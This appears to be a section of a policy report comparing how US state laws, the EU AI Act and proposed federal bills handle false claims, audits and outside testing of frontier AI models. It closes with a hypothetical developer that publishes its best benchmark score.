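These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, limits it to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control.

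The ban on false statements therefore applies mainly to claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. It could apply, for example, if Anthropic misrepresented the evidence for its judgement that Mythos 5.1 can't replace rare weapons experts. It would almost certainly not cover a false maths score. The ban also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly reported a low score from poor testing would have a good defence, unless its conclusion was unreasonable.

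An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI criticises the lack of outside checks and quotes California's own expert report: "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims".

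New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) has almost the same reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it imposes no duties yet.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires a yearly audit, an idea that California had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

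Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets unredacted versions of what the developer published and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

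The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether its scores are right. The two could overlap, because the audited section includes the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a company had misreported a bioweapons test would have good reason to mention it. The law's stated purpose for the machine-readable summaries is "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a summary can still omit the settings needed to repeat the test.

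NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier AI has no recognised auditing standards or certified auditors. The objection has some merit, since few organisations have done such work. But checking whether a company published the right documents and followed its own procedures is much easier than judging whether its model is dangerous. Companies also have until 2028 to prepare, and a yearly compliance audit does not need the deep, continuous access required at the higher AI Assurance Levels.

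### The EU's rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers testing and evaluation results, and to give it to regulators on request. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable ones, must also evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so these fines could be far larger than the American ones.

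The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply. Its safety chapter comes closer than the other rules to what a sceptical reader would want. Companies that sign it agree to make their evaluations of systemic risk rigorous and reproducible, and to report to the AI Office on how they ran and scored the tests, how they elicited the model's abilities and, where relevant, how it compared with people. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless they can show the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

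The public sees much less of this. Companies publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office may be able to check a result that outsiders can't. Companies can also decline to sign the code of practice, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

### Proposals from October and November 2026

Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require outside assessments of catastrophic risk. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes. On October 16, Politico published a confidential alternative that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

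Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that they would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and that the developer could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the result. They would not need a licence, however, and Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

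Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Other critics objected that a dangerous model would be hard to stop. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. But Hashim said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

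TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other issues. Critics had some reason to expect more from Anthropic, which had called in June for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Quartz (2026).

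Bullock's worry is reasonable, and it partly applies to Illinois, which requires auditors to have demonstrated competence but doesn't license them either. Licensing is difficult while nobody agrees on the standards, so the draft's ban on setting standards later is a more serious flaw than its lack of a licensing requirement now, especially because the draft would override Illinois's audit requirement.

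The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, is weaker still. The Next Web reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. A company can keep that promise without letting anyone test a particular model.

### Whether any rule covers a launch-post score

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 80% on a public coding benchmark. The developer had run the test ten times, with an average score of 74%, and published the best result without mentioning the others.

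- **FTC:** The developer has a record of the 80% run. The FTC could argue that buyers would take 80% to be typical, but the developer doesn't have to publish anything unless the FTC wins an order like Workado's.
- **SEC:** The claim is a problem only if the missing six points would matter to investors.
- **California, New York and Illinois:** The score doesn't concern catastrophic risk, so the developer needn't report it, and the ban on false statements doesn't apply.
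- **EU:** The score may belong in the technical documentation, where regulators could ask about it. Customers and rival developers have no right to see that documentation.

None of these rules requires the developer to have an outsider check the score, or to publish enough for someone else to repeat the test. The Anthropic draft and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't change this, because their outside assessments are about catastrophic risk.

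There is a good case for regulating safety claims more strictly than coding scores, since a wrong safety claim could lead to deaths, while a wrong coding score mostly costs money. But a law could require developers to publish a description of the evidence beside each score, as Workado must. Large customers can already write the same requirement into their contracts.
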